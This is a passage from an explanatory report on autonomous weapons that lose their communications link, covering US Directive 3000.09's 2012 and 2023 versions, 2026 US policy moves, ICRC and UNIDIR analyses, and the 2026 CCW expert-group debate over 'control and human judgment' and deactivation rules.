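| If the weapon can't keep to the limits | It stops or seeks operator input | The same |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon meets these requirements | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised weapons exempt from senior review | Local defence of crewed bases and vehicles, but not against human targets | Also defence of uncrewed vehicles, and only against equipment |
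| Changes to an approved weapon | No rule on renewed approval | New approval if the software, setting, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Can't remove the legal review | States no such exception, though a separate clause requires legal reviews |

Dropping the lost-communications sentence probably changed less than it appears to. Even in 2012, senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside the listed policies. Under the 2023 text, a drone programmed to choose new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs senior approval too. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original text, goes through the new one clause by clause in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* and says he comments only on the most significant changes. In his note on the clause that used to contain the sentence, he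 explains the new rule on autonomous modes but doesn't mention the deletion.

Dropping the 2012 sentence still took away a simple test for engineers, who could cut the link and see whether the weapon attacked anything new. The sentence also governed how designers built the weapon, whereas the current exemption depends on how they intend it to function. Suppose a drone is meant only to finish attacks, but its tracker jumps to another vehicle after the link fails. The 2012 sentence addressed that case directly, while the current policy covers it under the general duty to minimise failures. The Department of Defense defines failure to include communications degradation, jamming and spoofing, but adds that minimising failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets".

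Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed the added design constraints and review requirements but criticised changes to the definitions. Scharre reads the new geographic limit as barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons with no limits on where or how long they operate. He also calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure".

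### What the directive leaves open

Neither version requires an autonomous weapon to stop just because it loses its link. The 2012 sentence applied only to semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagement within the limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain operator input, and without a link it can only end the engagement. While it is within its area and time limits, it may keep searching and attacking. The directive sets no maximum for either limit, so the 30-minute search in the example could comply, and so could a much longer one.

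The directive is less clear about supervised weapons, which can select targets themselves but must allow an operator to intervene before they cause unacceptable damage, even after a failure. Since failure includes jamming, the definitions seem to call for some fallback when the network goes down, perhaps an automatic stop, but the directive doesn't specify one. This omission matters more now than it did in 2012. According to Scharre, the 2012 text exempted a supervised weapon from review only if it was in the same place as people who could shut it down by hand. The 2023 text removed that condition.

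US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They may exercise that judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the type of target. According to Tan, American diplomats described the standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. The policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appears in the policy. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for that revision, made the same point in May 2025.

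The directive also exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, and gives wire-guided ones as an example. This exemption seems to cover a fibre-optic drone that a soldier steers all the way to impact, but probably not one with software that takes over when the cable breaks.

It is hard to know how strictly officials apply the review. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it, according to DefenseScoop (2023). After the 2023 revision the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Tan infers that the US military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has not said so directly.

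### Changes under way in 2026, and the British approach

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update of the directive within 90 days, and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and no new text appears to have been made public by early December. The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do either with a drone that has lost its link, so the update ought to explain how the requirement applies to such a drone. The memorandum also places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators, as Nguyen and Horowitz discuss for the Council on Foreign Relations.

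Congress may write its own rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require ways for operators to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators can't use manual control when their commands don't reach the weapon, so the bill would be more useful here if it also stated what the weapon must do until contact returns.

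The draft also provides for records of how a weapon selected its targets, and for a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These could show how drones behave after losing a link, if the data can be recovered, which is difficult when the drone explodes. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons work against an adapting enemy, although this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

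Britain relies on the broader principle of "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which the Ministry of Defence called for in a June 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Such involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand, but only the preset limits still apply when the link is lost. Like the American directive, the British paper gives no figure for how large an area or how long a search those limits may allow.

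## Can humans control a weapon they cannot reach?

Nobody can call back a weapon they cannot reach, but people can decide before launch what it may attack, where it may go and when it must stop. Governments have argued about whether such limits are enough in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a report that calls for "control and human judgment". In November the treaty's members told the group to keep drafting until 2028, but did not settle whether the result will be binding.

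### What a supervisor needs

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, raised the problem with the GGE in 2019. According to its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a person supervising an autonomous system must know what is happening, have enough time to intervene, and have a means of doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls.

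When the link is lost, the operator usually loses both the information needed to decide whether to stop the weapon and the ability to stop it. If only the downlink fails, the operator may still be able to order the weapon to abort, but won't know whether to. If only the uplink fails, the operator can watch the weapon approach a bus full of civilians but can't intervene. A sailor can still switch off a ship's gun by hand, but nobody can do that to a drone 30 km away.

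The ICRC consulted robotics experts in June 2018 about experience with civilian systems. Safety standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision and for intervention or a fail-safe. The ICRC concluded that supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate were "absolute minimum requirements" for autonomous weapons too. It considered them insufficient because operators may trust a machine too readily, misunderstand the situation, or feel less responsible for what the machine does.

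The ICRC also said that people can make the consequences of using a weapon more predictable by limiting its task, surroundings, operating time and area in advance. Predictability differs from reliability, which is about how often a system fails. A drone that hits every truck it finds is reliable, but its commander may still be unable to predict which truck it will hit, or where and when. Limits reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it. The ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, except in the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments.

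### UNIDIR on lost communications

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) for the GGE, treats connectivity as a design decision. Armed forces want autonomy for places where communication is difficult or risky, such as under water, in space or near jammers. But nothing technical prevents an autonomous weapon from having a link, and its designers can choose when and how often it connects. For example, seawater blocks most radio signals, but designers can program an underwater vehicle to surface for permission before it attacks. Designers also decide what a weapon does if an enemy cuts the link.

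UNIDIR was less confident about failsafes that rely on the weapon's own assessment. Software may classify an object with high confidence even when the object is unlike anything in its training data. If the software can't measure its own uncertainty, a failsafe meant to start when uncertainty is high may never start, a weakness that a simple timer doesn't have.

*Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports on six regional exercises in which UNIDIR put the question of control to 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries. Between September 2020 and June 2021, the experts discussed four fictional attacks on land in a war between two states. The scenarios differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether anyone was inside it, whether its location was known, and how great the risk to civilians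 was.

For each attack, the experts chose a suitable level of control for five steps: finding the target, identifying and tracking it, making the final checks, attacking, and assessing the result. They had four options:

- Full direct control: the operator does everything.
- Human in the loop: the system needs a person's approval for specific actions.
- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
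- Human off the loop: the system acts without supervision.

Few experts chose either full direct control or no supervision across the steps. The experts usually wanted the strictest control over the attack itself. The exception was an attack on a target at a known location with little or no risk to civilians, where their preferences were split almost evenly among all four options. UNIDIR used the scores to start discussions, not as statistical evidence, so they don't measure what experts in general think.

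If the link is lost under the two middle options, a weapon with a human in the loop can't attack because no approval arrives, but one with a human on the loop carries on and nobody can stop it. The human is then off the loop, which few of the experts wanted.

The legal experts thought both middle options could be acceptable, depending on the circumstances, but they assumed that some communication would always be available. Without it, they said, technical and military measures should prevent the weapon from doing anything that could break the law. Some military experts saw the ability to operate without a link as an important advantage, while others objected that commanders would no longer know what the weapon was doing or be able to intervene.

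The scenarios did not vary whether the link worked, so the exercises can't show how much autonomy the experts would have accepted without a working link. Persi Paoli and colleagues do describe a military drone that loses its link and follows a preset procedure much like a civilian drone's. A more autonomous drone might choose its own crash site, away from people and buildings. The example covers only where the drone flies, not whether it may still attack.

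### Acting during the attack or setting limits beforehand

One view is that people must remain able to act on their judgement while the weapon is operating. The legal argument for this rests on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires constant care to spare civilians. It also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one, which the attacker can't do without contact with the weapon.

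The other answer is that people can exercise control before launch. Soldiers already use shells and missiles they can't call back, and the law judges them on what they could reasonably expect when they fired. On this view, an autonomous weapon is acceptable if its limits are tight enough for its commander to foresee its effects.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's working draft of 18 December, listed limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area, and the number of engagements that the weapon may undertake autonomously. All of these limits can work without a link to the operator, though not equally well. A time limit needs only a clock, but an area limit depends on the weapon's position reading, which spoofing can falsify. A limit on engagements matters for an aircraft with several missiles, but not for a single drone that destroys itself in its first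 attack. A swarm of such drones would need a limit for the whole swarm.

The type of target matters because circumstances change after launch. The ICRC wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would include tanks. A house may be a lawful target only because soldiers are using it, and a family could be back inside before the weapon arrives. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in that time.

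A weapon can combine the two approaches. Suppose it needs fresh permission every 10 minutes and stops if none arrives. It can operate for at most 10 minutes after losing its link, and for 5 minutes on average if the link is equally likely to fail at any moment. The commander can end the attack by not renewing the permission, which works even when no signal gets through. But an enemy can also end the attack by jamming the link for 10 minutes.

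### The dispute in Geneva

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the GGE's last session under its old mandate, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript of the debate. Speech-recognition software produced this and the other UN transcripts of the talks, and they are not official records, so the delegates' exact words may differ.

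Earlier drafts had called for "human judgment and control". In den Bosch suggested "control and human judgment", and added that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. Israel welcomed the new word order because the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. It argued that people also exercise judgment when they design a weapon, plan its mission and activate it.

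Ireland's proposal required people to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", not just to make a judgement before launch. The American delegate took Ireland's concern to be that a long time could pass between the human judgement and the weapon's effects.

Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every shot, but it applies less well to weapons that search for half an hour, because a person would have time to intervene if the link worked.

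Finland said the Irish wording could mean that an operator must be able to intervene at any point, although every weapon has a point of no return. It suggested deleting the words "throughout the operation of the system", and added that an autonomous weapon's onboard software could abort the attack at any point. The software could break off an attack if it recognised an ambulance next to the target, but without a link it can't receive new information from the commander, such as news of a ceasefire.

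Norway replied that the Irish wording didn't require constant direct control. It read the wording to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time. Norway said a decision before activation could be enough for some attacks but not all, because the duty of constant care may require people to reassess as circumstances change. It proposed adding this point to the Irish text. It also wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had removed, as a practical way to require reauthorisation.

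Norway's version would probably allow a jammed drone to finish a 20-second dive at a chosen target. A 30-minute search among roads and villages would be hard to justify, because circumstances are likely to change and nobody could make a new judgement. A weapon on such a search would have to stop when it lost contact, or operate somewhere so empty that the attack would probably not need to be reassessed.

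Pakistan supported Ireland and objected to the word "provided" in the chair's text. Under that wording, a state could satisfy the requirement by predicting in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. When jamming cuts the link, a commander who planned the attack carefully has still taken care but has lost the capacity to intervene.

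Sri Lanka took the strictest position, calling indirect control a legal loophole that would let machines attack without real-time supervision. It argued that a responsible chain of command and timely deactivation both require real-time control. Taken literally, this would require every autonomous weapon to stop attacking as soon as its link failed. But Sri Lanka acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed efforts to find a compromise.

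The ICRC told the session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. This sounds less demanding than the 2019 minimum requirements, but the ICRC also insisted that the draft's measures, including deactivation, were mandatory. It explained that the deactivation clause requires users to be able to deactivate the weapon, not necessarily to do so.

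### What deactivation rules would require of a jammed weapon

Suppose a drone searches an area for tanks for 30 minutes. Jamming cuts its link after 5 minutes, and a ceasefire begins after 10. The proposals put to the GGE would have had different effects in this case.

Under the December 2025 draft, states should ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A state could rely on a radio command alone and claim to meet the first half of the clause, although the command is useless once jamming starts. A built-in mechanism would work without the link, but the draft didn't specify what should trigger it. A timer set for 30 minutes would satisfy the clause, even if the drone went on attacking for 20 minutes after the ceasefire. The clause would protect civilians better if it required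 a built-in mechanism and stated how soon after losing contact the weapon must stop.

China said that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically when disconnected. A drone built this way would stop after 5 minutes, well before the ceasefire. But China was arguing for a looser clause that would have developers include appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed", so the developer could decide that this drone needed none. China also had concerns about limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and wanted to keep only the limit on types of targets. That would remove the time limit, which is the most dependable restriction on a weapon without a link.

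The United States proposed measures to deactivate a weapon, "to the extent feasible", once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. After 5 minutes the drone is still serving its purpose by looking for tanks, so it may continue. The ceasefire arguably ends that purpose, but deactivating the drone by command isn't feasible because the command can't get through. A separate American clause on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an attack had the same qualification. The American delegate acknowledged that such measures are sometimes not feasible.

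The American model was Article 6(3) of the CCW's Amended Protocol II, which covers mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. It requires mines other than anti-personnel mines to have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, to the extent feasible, and a backup that deactivates them. The mines have no radio link, so the mechanism has to work by itself. A state that applied the same rule to its drones would fit them with timers, which are nearly always feasible.

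The same protocol is stricter about scattered anti-personnel mines. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and with the backup, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. These periods are far too long for a drone, but the approach would suit one well. A rule could set a maximum failure rate and a maximum time between losing the link and stopping, and engineers could test a weapon against both.

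Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep wording in the chair's text on the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon and on assurances that only a human can change its targets and mission parameters.

### The report of 4 September

Before the GGE adopted its report, in den Bosch stated for the record that the group understood its description of a lethal autonomous weapon to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript. A drone that normally waits for an operator's orders but can choose its own targets after losing the link would therefore seem to be covered. Attacking a particular formation that its users had identified would not by itself bring a drone under the description. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction. Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that "control and human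 judgment" created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control.

The group adopted the report by consensus that evening. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that In den Bosch summarised it the following week for the committee preparing the treaty's Review Conference. The report calls for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures. It also requires that people be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

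The words are in the order that Israel and others preferred. In den Bosch's summary doesn't cover deactivation. The text to consult on that is the final report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but didn't specify which. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as an incomplete record of the group's progress but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

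*Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) found that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. Yet a manufacturer's engineers often write the software that determines what a weapon does when it loses contact. Governments would have to pass the requirements on to the companies through contracts and legal reviews.

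### The mandate until 2028

The GGE's report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the group's text, without prejudging what kind of instrument it might become, and decide how the work should continue. More than 100 states wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate one, after Russia objected, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The United States was also reluctant to accept a binding agreement, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express. The conference instead gave the experts a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

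The experts will continue their work until 2028 and will recommend whether their text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). They could write a rule for lost links in that time, but all 128 parties to the treaty would have to agree to it. Russia told the preparatory committee in September that each state should decide what form human control takes, and it alone could block a rule that a weapon must stop when it loses contact.
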